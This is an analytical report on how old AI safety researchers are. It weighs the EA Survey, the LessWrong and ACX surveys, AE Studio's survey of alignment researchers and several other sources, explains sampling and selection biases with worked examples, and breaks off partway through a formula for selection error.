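# How old are AI safety researchers? The evidence and its limits

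## Who is being counted, and what an age figure can mean

AI safety research is meant to reduce serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Technical researchers test what AI models can do and how they fail, study the computations inside them (interpretability), and look for ways to make systems behave as people intend (alignment). Governance researchers work on the laws, standards and company rules under which firms build and release AI. No census of the field's ages seems to exist. The available figures cover only the people someone was able to reach, and how useful each figure is depends on who those people were and how the compiler learned their ages.

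AI safety researchers work in several kinds of place. In 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews with leading people in the field for MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with mentors. They divide the employers into the safety teams of large AI developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, for example), smaller technical organisations, university labs and governance organisations, and add independent researchers, some of whom live on grants. Governments also run their own institutes. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists someone from the Korea AI Safety Institute alongside people from Microsoft, ByteDance, Singapore Management University and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit.

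Not everyone at these organisations does research. *A genealogy of AI safety* sorts about 115 organisations into seven types, which include funders, training programmes and community bodies. A single organisation can also do more than one kind of work. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*, for example, describes a mission that combines policy analysis with training new governance specialists. A list of "people in AI safety" is therefore longer than a list of researchers, and may well have a different age profile.

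### Where the line falls

In this report, an AI safety researcher is a person whose main work is technical or governance research meant to reduce serious harm from AI. Other sources define the field differently. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find no consensus on which topics belong to it. They defend a broad definition that includes any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, such as work on biased algorithms or misinformation. They also document that safety researchers and organisations often speak more narrowly, as if the subject were catastrophic risk from future systems. The published literature is closer to the broad definition. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed papers, finds research on a wide range of risks across the whole life of an AI system. However, most of the people who have collected researchers' ages belong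 to the part of the field that focuses on catastrophic risk.

Anyone counting AI safety researchers has to define the field. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks AI research and works with analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wrote its own definition and trained a classifier to apply it to articles. The definition, set out in *How we define AI safety tools*, includes explainability and undesired bias but excludes most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, and ETO warns that public-policy research is less likely to qualify. A list of people built from those articles would include many fairness researchers whom a safety fellowship would not consider part of its field, and would omit many governance researchers. ETO asks readers to treat its numbers as estimates.

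The number of papers required to count as a safety researcher matters as much as the topic. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 9,634 authors whose papers fell entirely on the safety side of its keyword lists. Only 1,233, about one in eight, had two or more papers in the collection. Requiring two papers could raise or lower an age figure, because people with only one may be doctoral students at the start of their careers or established professors who tried the topic once.

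The median age of AI safety researchers depends on who is counted, and more than one answer can be correct. In an invented city, five fellows on a training programme are aged 22, 23, 24, 26 and 29. A safety non-profit employs five researchers, aged 27, 29, 31, 34 and 41. Six scientists at the university and local companies, aged 36, 39, 44, 47, 52 and 60, occasionally publish safety papers. The median age is 24 for the fellows alone and 31 for the non-profit's staff alone. It is 39 for everyone who publishes on safety, which includes the staff and the scientists but not the fellows, who have published nothing yet.

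### Effective altruism and the kinds of source

Some of the longest-running age figures come from surveys of the effective altruism community. *What is effective altruism?* describes effective altruism as a project, part research field and part community, that aims to find the best ways to help others and put them into practice. Scholars at Oxford University formalized it. It is not a profession or a branch of AI research, and its members donate money or choose careers to pursue that aim through causes that include global poverty, animal welfare and AI.

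Effective altruism is closely connected with AI safety. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* calls ideas from effective altruism "foundational" to the field, along with longtermism (the view that the long-run future should weigh heavily in present choices) and the study of existential risk. The same paper describes a familiar route into the field, in which a computer science student joins a campus group, reads the forums and ends up in a career on AI risk. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation rooted in effective altruism, has made AI its focus, as its web programme director explains in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*.

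The effective altruism community is a convenient source of age data because Rethink Priorities surveys it regularly and collects respondents' ages, most recently in the survey covered by its *EA Survey 2024*. But the people in the community and the people in AI safety only partly overlap. Respondents care about many causes; in Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, at least half of them thought that each cause on the list deserved significant resources. Some safety researchers were never part of the movement, and others have left it. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. This is an insider's impression rather than a measurement, but if it is right, the survey represents the field less well than it used to.

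Other evidence comes from surveys of the rationalist community, an online circle with many ties to effective altruism, and of people who work on alignment. Fellowships publish figures about the people they admit. Headcounts of the field give its growth and an uncertain figure for its size, but not its members' ages. One can also estimate ages one person at a time from staff pages and CVs.

### Median, mean and skew

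A group's age profile is the full distribution of its members' ages, including the middle, the spread, and the tails of very young and much older members. Most sources give only one number from this distribution. The median is the age of the middle person when everyone is ordered by age. The mean is the sum of the ages divided by the number of people.

If nine hypothetical researchers are aged 23, 25, 26, 27, 28, 29, 31, 32 and 58, their median age is the fifth, 28. Their mean age is 279 ÷ 9 = 31, although only two of them are older than that. If a second 31-year-old replaced the 58-year-old, the mean would fall to 252 ÷ 9 = 28 and the median would still be 28.

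Two reports of an "average age" can differ by three or four years only because one gives the median and the other the mean. Ages in a young field are usually skewed, with a longer tail on the older side, because hardly anyone starts before 20 and a few people carry on past 60. Such a tail tends to pull the mean above the median. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*, an analysis of the 2020 EA Survey, reports a median of 27 and a mean of 30. The gap was wider among respondents who came to the survey through the movement's newsletter, with a median of 30 and a mean of 34, and about a tenth of them were 53 or older. Among those who came through the EA Forum, a discussion site, the median was 26 and the mean 27, and about a tenth were 33 or older.

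### Whom a figure reaches, and when

The newsletter and the forum were both part of the survey's sampling frame, the lists and channels through which its organisers could reach people. In that analysis, the median age by channel ranged from 26, for the forum and local groups, to 31, for Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. The figure of 31 is based on at most 37 people, so it is imprecise. Even so, a different mix of channels would have produced a somewhat different age for the same community. *EA Survey 2019 Series* acknowledges that no sampling frame is known to be representative and that its own is skewed towards subscribers to the movement's media.

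A coverage gap is the part of the population that the frame misses. The EA Survey, for example, misses a safety researcher who has drifted away from effective altruism and no longer reads its newsletter. A count based on organisations' staff pages misses an independent researcher working on a grant.

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who received it but did not answer. Suppose a questionnaire goes to 100 researchers, half of them under 35, and 40 of the younger half reply but only 10 of the older half. Then 80% of the replies come from people under 35, who make up only half of the field. Sending out ten times as many questionnaires would not reduce the bias if each group's response rate stayed the same.

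Rethink Priorities partly checked for this by comparing respondents who didn't want an invitation to the next survey with those who did, since reluctant respondents may resemble people who never respond. The median age was 28 in the reluctant group and 27 or 28 in the willing group. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison still includes only people who responded. A smaller problem is that some respondents didn't give their age. Of the 2,044 people in the breakdown by channel, 1,598 did.

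An age figure also depends on whether it describes a stock, which is everyone in the field on one date, or an intake, which is the people who join during a period. If a field has admitted the same number of 25-year-olds every year for ten years and lost none of them, the mean age of each intake is 25, but the stock runs from 25 to 34, with a mean of 29.5. A fellowship cohort is an intake and a staff page shows a stock, so anyone comparing them should expect the fellows to look younger even if recruitment has not changed.

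Entry age is how old a person was when they first joined, so it depends on what counts as joining. Someone might discover effective altruism at 21, start a fellowship at 26 and take a paid safety job at 27. Three sources could record three different entry ages for that person.

### Ages worked out from other dates

*Women in Science* (2024) lists three ways to learn how old scientists are: a national register with birth years, the scientists' own answers, and an estimate from publication data. AI safety has no register. Where nobody has asked the researchers, the remaining option is an age proxy, an estimate of age from another recorded fact, usually the year of a first degree. For example, a researcher who finished a bachelor's degree in 2016, at the usual age of about 22, would be about 32 in 2026. This method tends to underestimate age, because few people graduate much before 21 but some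 graduate at 30 or 40, and the estimates for them are eight or eighteen years too low.

Kwiek and Roszka (2022), in *Academic vs. biological age in research on academic careers*, tested a related proxy, the number of years since a person's first indexed publication, on 20,569 Polish academics whose birth years they had from a national register. In the sciences, the proxy's correlation with age ranged from 0.82 in biochemistry to 0.90 in immunology and microbiology, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means no linear relation. The correlation was 0.49 in psychology, 0.43 in economics, and 0.35 in the arts and humanities, partly because Polish scholars in those subjects came late to international journals. Even so, the proxy may be unreliable for governance researchers, many of whom trained in law, politics or philosophy. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee accurate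 ages, since a proxy that made everyone exactly three years too young would still correlate perfectly with true age.

Publication dates can also miss the early years of a researcher's work in this field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts how researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. A person may write on its forums for years before publishing a journal or conference paper, if they ever do.

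### Age, career stage and years in the field

Earlier work reviewed in *Research Method Usage across Academic Ages in Library and Information Science* (2026) also found that the year of first publication follows the year of a doctorate more closely than the year of birth. A first paper is therefore better evidence of career stage than of age, since people at the same career stage can differ in age. Age can also be a poor guide to tenure, the number of years a person has spent in AI safety. A 45-year-old software engineer who has just joined a safety team has two decades of work experience but no tenure, while her supervisor may be 28 with six years in the field.

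Such moves from other work seem to be common. yams and colleagues report that the people they call iterators, who are strong at designing and running experiments quickly, had "almost universally" proved themselves elsewhere before they entered AI safety, often as engineers or academics. This judgement comes from interviews about hiring rather than a count, but it is reason enough not to read "new to the field" as "young". "Early-career" and "junior" are not much better as guides to age, since a person can start a second career at 40. If safety teams hired many experienced engineers in one year, the average age of the field could rise while its average tenure fell.

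## Surveys of the effective altruism and rationalist communities

The EA Survey has recorded ages since 2014, which makes it one of the longest series for a community close to AI safety. The latest edition with published ages opened in December 2024 (*Please Take the EA Survey 2024*, 2024) and had 2,078 respondents. Their mean age was 32.4 and their median age 31. They had first got involved in effective altruism at a mean age of 26.7 and a median of 24.

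Respondents' mean age was 32.4, and their mean age when they got involved was 26.7. If much the same people answered both questions, the average respondent had been involved for about 5.7 years. Half had joined by about age 24, but a smaller number who joined later in life raise the mean by almost three years. Respondents decide for themselves what counts as getting involved, and it may mean no more than joining a student group or starting to donate.

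Random error in these figures is probably small. In a 2024 survey of readers of LessWrong, a rationalist discussion site, ages had a standard deviation of 10.1 years. If ages in the EA Survey vary about as much, the 95% margin of error on a mean from 2,078 people is 1.96 × 10.1 ÷ √2,078, or about 0.4 years. However, that formula assumes a random sample, and these people chose to answer an open invitation. One local organiser replied to the invitation by asking when the survey would close, to plan how to get group members to fill it in. The sample's mean age may therefore depend partly on which groups have organisers who urge members to respond.

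The analysts' method of calculating ages also introduces a small error. For the 2020 edition, Rethink Priorities subtracted the year of birth from the current year, which adds a year to the age of anyone who hasn't yet had their birthday that year. If the analysts did the same in 2024, few people would be affected, since the survey opened in December.

### Ten years of ageing

The median age of respondents rose by six years between 2014 and 2024, and the mean rose by 5.1 years. The analysts' table of ages doesn't include sample sizes, so the last column below gives how many people answered the gender question, as a rough guide to how many took part.

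| Year | Mean age | Median age | Answered the gender question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 27.36 | 25 | 863 |
| 2015 | 28.36 | 26 | 1,911 |
| 2017 | 29.68 | 27 | 1,160 |
| 2018 | 30.95 | 28 | 2,651 |
| 2019 | 30.67 | 28 | 2,111 |
| 2020 | 29.66 | 27 | 1,621 |
| 2022 | 30.64 | 29 | 3,245 |
| 2024 | 32.44 | 31 | 1,916 |

The mean age rose unevenly. It reached 30.95 in 2018, fell by 1.3 years over the next two years, and did not pass its 2018 peak until 2024. People still quote the 2020 figures, sometimes giving the mean as 29, as Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* does, rather than the table's 29.66. About 80% of respondents in 2020 were younger than 35 or so, and numbers dropped sharply above that age.

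The median age in the EA Survey rose from 27 to 31 in the four years after 2020. The median age of a group that nobody joined or left would also rise by one year every year, but the matching rate does not show that the movement has stopped recruiting.

The other numbers don't fit that conclusion well. The mean rose by only 2.8 years over the same period, when in a closed group it would have risen by four. The ages in 2020 were also unusually low. Over the six years from 2018, the median rose by three years and the mean by 1.5.

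Most of the people who answered in 2024 had probably not answered in 2022. The survey team used account log-ins and email addresses to look for the earlier respondents in the new data. The counts they posted imply that about 3,200 people from 2022 could be traced and that roughly 730 of them answered again, which would be about a third of the 2024 sample. The others in that sample may have joined since, skipped the earlier survey or used a different email address. The movement seems open to newcomers now. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) describes its programmes as growing again and wants them to keep growing in 2026, but that growth came after the survey, so it is weak evidence about recruitment between 2020 and 2024.

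Part of the ageing comes from people joining later in life. In the 2024 data, earlier cohorts had got involved at about 25 on average, and more recent ones at about 28. But this comparison includes only people who stayed long enough to answer the 2024 survey. If those who joined at 40 in 2012 have since left at a higher rate than those who joined at 20, the 2012 cohort now looks younger at entry than it was.

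With that caution, one can roughly split the rise in mean age from 2014 to 2024. If the 2014 respondents had joined at 25 on average, as the older cohorts in the 2024 data did, their mean age of 27.4 would imply about 2.4 years of involvement, against 5.7 years for the 2024 respondents. Longer membership would then account for about 3.3 years of the rise, and a higher entry age for 1.7. That seems plausible, since the movement was only a few years old in 2014 and had no long-standing members yet.

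The 2024 sample also had fewer students (23.3%) and more people in work (56.7% had full-time jobs) than the 2022 sample. The share still deciding on a career strategy fell from 19.6% to 14%. The students of 2022 may have graduated and found jobs, or students may have become less likely to answer the survey.

The second possibility deserves attention because the sample shrank so much. The number of people who gave their gender fell by 41% between the two editions. A drop that large can raise the average age even if nobody gets older. Suppose 1,000 people answer a survey, 300 students with a mean age of 22 and 700 others with a mean age of 34. The overall mean is 30.4. Two years later, only 600 people answer, 140 students and 460 others, and each group's mean age is unchanged. The overall mean is now 31.2.

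In this invented example, the change in the mix of respondents adds 0.8 years to the mean age. The mean in the real survey rose by 1.8 years from 2022 to 2024, so a similar change could account for a little under half of that. The tracing exercise could show whether younger respondents were more likely to disappear, but the team broke down the published results by political views, not age.

### Who answers, and who comes to conferences

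Nobody knows the true composition of the community, so the analysts still can't tell how representative the 2024 survey is. They suspect that less engaged members are less likely to take part.

Among survey respondents who rated their engagement 4 or 5 out of 5, 42.4% said their main approach to doing good was to work full time on an important cause, compared with 11.7% of those who rated it lower and 28.7% of all respondents. These percentages are consistent with about 55% of the sample being highly engaged (0.55 × 42.4 + 0.45 × 11.7 ≈ 28.6). The share in the whole community is unknown, but it is probably well below half if the community includes everyone who reads the newsletter or gives to a recommended charity.

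The survey may miss people who are less involved in the community, which could make its average age too low or too high. Some of them may be older people who donate but otherwise take little part. In a reply to *Where Are the Older People in Our Movement?* (Bar, 2025), Patrick Gruban, who heard of effective altruism at 40 and is now 50, writes that he is usually the oldest person in his local group. He says others his age mostly see donations as their way of contributing, which takes less involvement in the community. But a student who went to two meetings of a campus group is also unlikely to fill in a long questionnaire, and missing such people would make the sample too old.

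Bar had walked around EA Global, the movement's main conference, in the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2025 and guessed that the average age there was around the mid-20s. A commenter on his post, OllieBase, replied that attendees who answered the feedback survey had a mean age of 30 and a median of 29, and that people consistently underestimate the age of this crowd. The survey is better evidence than Bar's impression, though non-response may bias it, perhaps because older attendees are more conscientious about filling in feedback forms. But for the true mean to be 25, respondents would have to be five years older on average than attendees as a whole, which seems a lot.

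The median age at the conference was two years lower than in the EA Survey, which had opened only two months earlier. Some older members may have less time to travel, and another commenter, Chris Leong, expects more senior people to have more responsibilities that compete with attending. A conference in one city also attracts a different mix of people from an online survey, so the gap is not evidence that either figure is wrong.

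In the same discussion, David Moss, who works on the EA Survey, gave the community's latest age figures as "median 31, mean 22.4". The mean is a misprint for 32.4, the value in the survey report he co-wrote. With a median of 31, a mean of 22.4 would require the younger half of respondents to average less than 14. It would also be lower than the average age at which respondents joined the community, 26.7.

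### LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten

Surveys of the rationalist community also cover people around AI safety. LessWrong, the community's main discussion site, hosts a lot of writing on AI alignment, and its users have run an unofficial survey of themselves in most years since 2009. Like the EA Survey, it includes only people who see the invitation and choose to answer.

In the edition that opened in December 2023, 552 people gave their age. The mean was 30.5 and the median 29. A quarter were 24 or younger and a quarter were 36 or older. (The organiser's explanation of these numbers puts the upper quartile at 34, but his count by age band agrees with 36.) Only 47 respondents were under 20, and only 25 were 50 or older.

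The next edition, a year later, had only 274 answers to the age question, with a mean of 32, a median of 31 and quartiles of 25 and 37. The median had risen by two years in about twelve months, which is faster than a closed group can age, so the mix of respondents must have changed. Students fell from 26% of the sample to 19%. Half as many people answered, and the share who said they had taken an earlier edition rose from 31% to 52%. Repeat respondents tend to be older. A similar shift may have happened in the EA Survey between 2022 and 2024.

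Another edition ran until early January 2026, and the organiser planned to publish an analysis later that month. No age figures from it seem to have appeared.

In the older editions, the mean age was 27 in every survey from 2009 to 2014 and had risen only to 28 by 2016, according to *2022 Survey Results*. Young people were evidently joining, and others leaving or at least no longer answering, fast enough to offset the ageing of those who stayed. The post compares this to a college campus, where the average age barely changes because new students replace those who leave each year. The mean rose by about four years between 2016 and 2024, but the number of participants fell from more than 3,000 to 279.

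Respondents in 2024 had been in the community for 6.6 years on average. Subtracting that from their mean age gives an estimated entry age of about 25, a little below the EA Survey's 26.7.

Both 2024 surveys had a median age of 31, but they partly cover the same people, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. In the LessWrong survey, 26% of those who answered the question considered themselves members of the effective altruism community, and another 31% chose "sorta".

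Readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander with a large rationalist following, are a good deal older than LessWrong's. The blog's surveys get thousands of responses, compared with hundreds for LessWrong's. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, by the organiser of the LessWrong survey, reports that ACX respondents in early 2025 had a mean age of 37.6 and a median age of 40. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of adults in the United States, the mean was 50.0 and the median was 49.

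A median above the mean is surprising in a group with a longer tail on the older side. The ages may have been rounded to the nearest ten years, in which case a median of 40 would mean only that the middle respondent was between about 35 and 45. This is a guess, since the comparison's author doesn't mention any rounding. He does warn that he was a novice at having AI write his analysis code and that readers should be suspicious of the results. Even so, the gap between a mean of 37.6 and LessWrong's 32 is too large to ignore. He treats both readerships as reasonable approximations of "the rationalist community", which may be adequate for some purposes, but the typical age of rationalists depends heavily on which readership is surveyed.

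### From the community to the researchers

The EA Survey covers many people besides AI safety researchers. In 2024, only 18.5% of respondents named research of any kind, including work on global health and animal welfare, as their main strategy for having an impact through their careers. Another 15% were earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. AE Studio, which has also surveyed alignment researchers directly, explains in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* that its survey of effective altruists was for people who spent more than five hours a week on a specific cause, whereas the EA Survey also includes donors and people still choosing what to do.

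The average age of a large group barely constrains the average age of a small part of it. Suppose one respondent in ten is a safety researcher. If the researchers' mean age is 28, the other respondents must have a mean of 32.9 to give the overall mean of 32.4. If the researchers' mean is 38, the others must have a mean of 31.8. Both are plausible, so the survey is compatible with researchers being several years younger or older than the community.

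It is also unclear whether the researchers are older or younger on average than the wider group surveyed. Counting only researchers leaves out most of the people who are still deciding on a career, many of whom are probably students, and so raises the average age. It also leaves out people who mainly contribute money, who may well be older than the rest, in which case the average falls. Without ages for each group, there is no way to tell which effect is larger.

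The survey over-represents highly engaged members, which probably makes its sample somewhat more like the people who do safety work. In an earlier edition, Rethink Priorities found that support for longtermist causes, which include reducing AI risk, increased with engagement, and in 2024 highly engaged respondents were also more likely to be pursuing research. The over-representation doesn't make the sample more representative of safety researchers outside the movement.

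For the field as a whole, those outsiders matter as much as the insiders. If a share *p* of safety researchers belongs to the effective altruism community, the mean age of the field is

*p* × (mean age of the researchers inside) + (1 − *p*) × (mean age of the researchers outside).

If half of AI safety researchers were in the effective altruism community, with a mean age of 30, and half were outside it, with a mean age of 38, the overall mean would be 34. The published EA Survey results don't include the share of researchers in the community or the mean age of either group. The survey's mean age of 32.4 covers all respondents, whatever they work on.

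The trend in median age is also hard to apply to AI safety researchers. Rethink Priorities notes in its review of members' priorities that global health and poverty dominated the early surveys, so the median of 25 in 2014 describes a movement with different interests. The rise to 31 doesn't mean that safety researchers became six years older. People who joined the movement in 2014 and now work on AI safety are ten years older, but the field's average age also depends on how many people have entered it since, and at what age.

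80,000 Hours, which focuses on AI, asks for age in its user survey and presents the answers in a chart. It recruited respondents by emailing everyone it had advised, some of the applicants it had turned down and people it had helped into jobs, and by putting a banner on its website. The chart therefore describes people who have looked for career advice. Many of them will not have gone into AI safety, and established researchers have little reason to be among the respondents.

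A breakdown of ages in the EA Survey by type of work would be more useful than any of this, but no split by AI safety work, or by the priority people give to AI, seems to have been published. Rethink Priorities' planned series for the 2024 edition covers demographics, how people get involved, cause prioritisation, community information and geography, with possible supplements. Its analysts have respondents' ages and their answers about causes and careers, and they offer to produce particular results on request. A newer edition may also help. In early 2025 the team mentioned a smaller interim survey that year and a full one in 2026, but ages from either do not seem to be public yet.

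The LessWrong data could give a partial answer sooner. In the 2024 edition, 62 people said they considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, and another 75 said "sorta". The organiser shares the individual answers of respondents who gave permission, so anyone could calculate the median age of those among the 62 who did. The result would still rest on a few dozen volunteers, some of whom may not do alignment research.

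## Surveys of AI safety researchers themselves

Only one survey of AI safety researchers seems to have published anything about their ages. AE Studio, a for-profit company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in early 2024, and most of them were under 30. Other surveys either recorded how many years respondents had worked in their field or published only respondents' opinions.

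### The AE Studio survey

AE Studio ran parallel surveys of technical alignment researchers and of effective altruists active in other causes, covering age, personality, moral values and views on AI. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes the researchers as "mainly under 30". *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* adds that most of the roughly 250 effective altruists were over 30. The text of the two posts gives no mean, median or exact percentage for age.

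If most respondents were under 30, their median age was 29 or lower, but older researchers could have raised the mean above 30.

"Most" could also mean barely more than half. If 55% of the respondents were under 30, a random sample of this size would have a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points, giving a range of 46% to 64% for the true share. We couldn't conclude from this that most alignment researchers were under 30. The share of respondents under 30 would have to be about 59% or more to rule out an even split.

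AE Studio published the anonymised answers to both surveys in a repository, *alignment survey dashboard*, along with the code for a tool that filters and compares them. Readers should be able to use these to find the exact age distribution, including the median, and to check whether respondents with more experience were much older.

The two samples also allow a direct comparison between alignment researchers and other effective altruists, which the EA Survey's published results do not. The researchers were younger, with a median age below 30, while the other group's median was 30 or above. The gap may be small, because medians of 29 and 31 would fit these results as well as medians of 26 and 35. The researchers were also newer to their field, which may explain part of the age difference. About 40% of them had been involved for two years or more, compared with about 65% of the other effective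 altruists.

### How the researchers were found

Almost all the respondents came through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, which linked to an online form. For each researcher who completed it, AE Studio promised to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation of that person's choice. In its announcement post, *Survey for alignment researchers!*, AE Studio estimated that the survey would take 10 to 15 minutes.

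When a reader asked in the comments whether "alignment researcher" included people who had only taken an introductory course or were taking part in MATS, AE Studio replied that the form had places to record such details and encouraged "anyone who is associated with alignment" to respond. Only researchers with current grant funding were eligible for donations. The donations add up to 93 researchers, about three-quarters of the sample. Some of the others may have been eligible but responded after 9 March, too late for a donation.

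Respondents who named their employer came from 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the non-profits Redwood Research and METR, Carnegie Mellon University, and several training programmes. (The published list has 25 entries, but AI Safety Camp appears twice.) Google DeepMind is not listed, though its researchers may have responded without naming their employer.

The list shows variety, but it is weak evidence of the sample's age profile because an organisation needed only one respondent to appear on it. A sample with one person from Anthropic and thirty from AI Safety Camp would produce the same list as a sample with the numbers reversed, though the second would probably be older.

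### Was the sample too junior?

One commenter on the results doubted that the respondents were who most readers would picture as alignment researchers. He had started the survey himself, found it long and given up. He expected busy people to do the same, and thought many would be reluctant to answer questions from a little-known company. He therefore thought those who finished would tend to be more junior, less involved in the field and often not fully employed in it. He called this speculation and said he had written it hastily.

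AE Studio replied that about 80% of the researchers were receiving funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. It also pointed to the range of organisations, and said that the survey took about 15 minutes, so a $40 donation worked out to $160 an hour.

This reply is a good answer to the suspicion that the respondents were mostly hobbyists, but a weaker one to the claim that they were junior. If 75% had more than a year's experience but only 40% had two years or more, then 60% had less than two years, including 25% with a year or less. That could be an accurate picture of a fast-growing field with many newcomers. Newcomers are not always young, however, so these percentages don't show how old the respondents were.

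Support for pausing AI development gives a rough estimate of how many respondents had published a paper. Another commenter split the sample with the data tool and found that about 55% of those with a paper supported a pause, compared with 75% of those without one. AE Studio put support for a pause or slowdown across the whole sample at roughly two-thirds. If that figure was 65%, half of the respondents had a paper, and if it was 67%, about 40% did (0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 75 = 67). These percentages are all approximate, but a sizeable part of the sample had probably not published a paper.

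The same commenter had heard about the survey in AI Safety Camp's Slack chat. The programme's funding was in doubt at the time, and he took part mainly to direct $40 to it, although he wasn't sure he had done enough to count as an alignment researcher. AI Safety Camp was the most popular choice for donations, with 37 of the 93. AE Studio replied that only 7 of 124 participants had said they were involved with the programme, and that its public appeal for money may explain its popularity. They could both be right, since someone who had taken part in the camp a year earlier might no longer have listed it as an affiliation.

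The ratio of men to women suggests a more senior sample. A representative of MATS wrote that the ratio was four to one among its scholars in the winter of 2023–24 and twelve to one among their mentors. Among the survey's respondents it was almost nine to one, closer to the mentors' ratio. But LessWrong's readers are mostly men, so a survey advertised there could produce that ratio from people at any career stage.

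LessWrong's readership is a larger problem for the age result. The median respondent to the site's own survey, which opened in December 2023, was 29. The finding that most alignment researchers were under 30 may therefore reflect where AE Studio recruited as much as the ages of researchers in general. University safety researchers who never read the site were unlikely to see the invitation, and they may well be older.

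### Other surveys of the field

None of the other surveys that included AI safety researchers establishes how old they are. The Summit on Existential Security, an event for leaders in work on existential risk, surveyed its attendees in February 2026. The published results cover the 59 people who agreed to share their answers. They include estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, estimates of when human-level AI would arrive, and opinions on which work should get more resources, but not the respondents' ages. Even if ages were included, they would describe only people senior enough to be invited to a leaders' meeting. One commenter objected that the invitations favoured a particular cluster of views, so the attendees may not represent the field's leaders either.

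*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is limited mainly by how few safety researchers it included. Most of its 111 respondents were academics, and only ten were safety researchers. Most of those ten had come through a single fellowship in Cambridge. Only seven of them seem to have answered the questions about AI risk, since the averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh (1.86 is 13/7, for example).

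Field promised in the survey's consent form not to collect personal information, which probably explains why the paper has no ages. The paper does plot respondents' years of professional experience in machine learning. Academics had the highest median, at about five years, so the safety researchers' median was lower. The survey had too few respondents for this to show much about the field.

Two earlier surveys covered people trying to enter AI safety. AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped newcomers, surveyed people interested in the field in early 2021. AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, received 61 responses to a survey announced on LessWrong, and most respondents said they would next look for a job, internship or fellowship. A later analysis of both surveys compared people in industry with academics and looked at what each group wanted to do next, but reported no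 ages. Any ages from these surveys would have described potential recruits. The organisers of the Alignment Jams, a series of research hackathons, offered to share their demographic results privately, so unpublished data on newcomers may exist.

Two recent surveys recorded experience. In *Expert Survey* (2025), in which specialists ranked research priorities in AI reliability and security, the largest group had spent 5 to 10 years in their main area of expertise, and the next largest 3 to 5 years. If people typically start in an area at about 23, when many begin graduate school, those with 5 to 10 years' experience would be 28 to 33. But the main area was mostly machine learning or computer science, and someone who switched to it at 35 would be 40 to 45 with the same experience. The questionnaire for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey of AI safety and ethics researchers, covers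 their research area, education and years of research experience, which would also allow only a rough guess at age.

The most detailed recent figures are for AI researchers in general. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a study of what AI researchers and the public believe about machine consciousness, gives the ages of 541 researchers:

| Age | Researchers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 18–25 | 47 | 8.7% |
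| 26–35 | 322 | 59.5% |
| 36–45 | 111 | 20.5% |
| 46–55 | 44 | 8.1% |
| 56–65 | 15 | 2.8% |
| Over 65 | 2 | 0.4% |

The median falls in the 26–35 band. If ages are spread evenly within each band, the median is about 32 or 33, the mean is about 34 or 35, and about a third of the researchers are under 30. The share under 30 could be anywhere from 9% to 68%, depending on how many of the people in the 26–35 band were in their late twenties. These researchers look somewhat older than AE Studio's, but the bands don't allow a firm comparison. The figures also don't separate safety researchers from everyone else.

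The next table compares the surveys. A dash means the survey has no response rate, which is unavoidable when anyone who sees a link can answer.

| Survey | Date | Who could take part | Respondents | Response rate | Age asked? | Ages published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Support | Early 2021 | People interested in AI safety | At least 120 | — | Not reported | No |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals | By 2022 or so | People reached through LessWrong | 61 | — | Not reported | No |
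| AE Studio, alignment researchers | Early 2024 | Mostly readers of LessWrong | About 125 | — | Yes | Only that most were under 30 |
| AE Studio, effective altruists | Early 2024 | Mostly readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum | About 250 | — | Yes | Only that most were over 30 |
| Field | Published 2025 | Machine learning authors and students, safety fellows | 111, including about 10 safety researchers | About 10% | Apparently not | No |
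| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* | Published 2025 | AI researchers in general | 541 who gave their age | — | Yes | Yes, in bands |
| Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | Invited leaders | 59 who agreed to publication | — | Apparently not | No |

### Sampling error and selection error

Even a published mean from AE Studio's survey would have two kinds of error. The first is random sampling error, which arises because any 125 people will differ a little from the field as a whole. It is fairly small. If researchers' ages have a standard deviation of 8 years, the 95% margin of error on the mean of a random sample of 125 is

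1.96 × 8 ÷ √125 ≈ 1.4 years.

The standard deviation is an assumption. If it were 10.1 years, as among LessWrong's respondents, the margin would be 1.8 years. In either case, a random sample of 125 could distinguish a field with a mean age of 28 from one with a mean of 35. Four times as many respondents would halve the margin.

The second kind is selection error, the combined effect of coverage gaps and non-response bias. Suppose that half of the field is junior, with a mean age of 27, and half is senior, with a mean age of 37. The true mean is 32. If junior researchers are three times as likely to respond, they make up three-quarters of the sample, and its mean is

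0.75 × 27 + 0.25 × 37 = 29.5 years.

The sample mean is 2.5 years too low, nearly twice the 1.4-year margin of random error. Ten times as many respondents would reduce the margin to about 0.4 years, but the mean would still be around 29.5, so a reader who saw only the margin would become more confident in a wrong estimate.

More generally, the selection error in a mean age is approximately

*r* × (*s* ÷ *p*) × *σ*,

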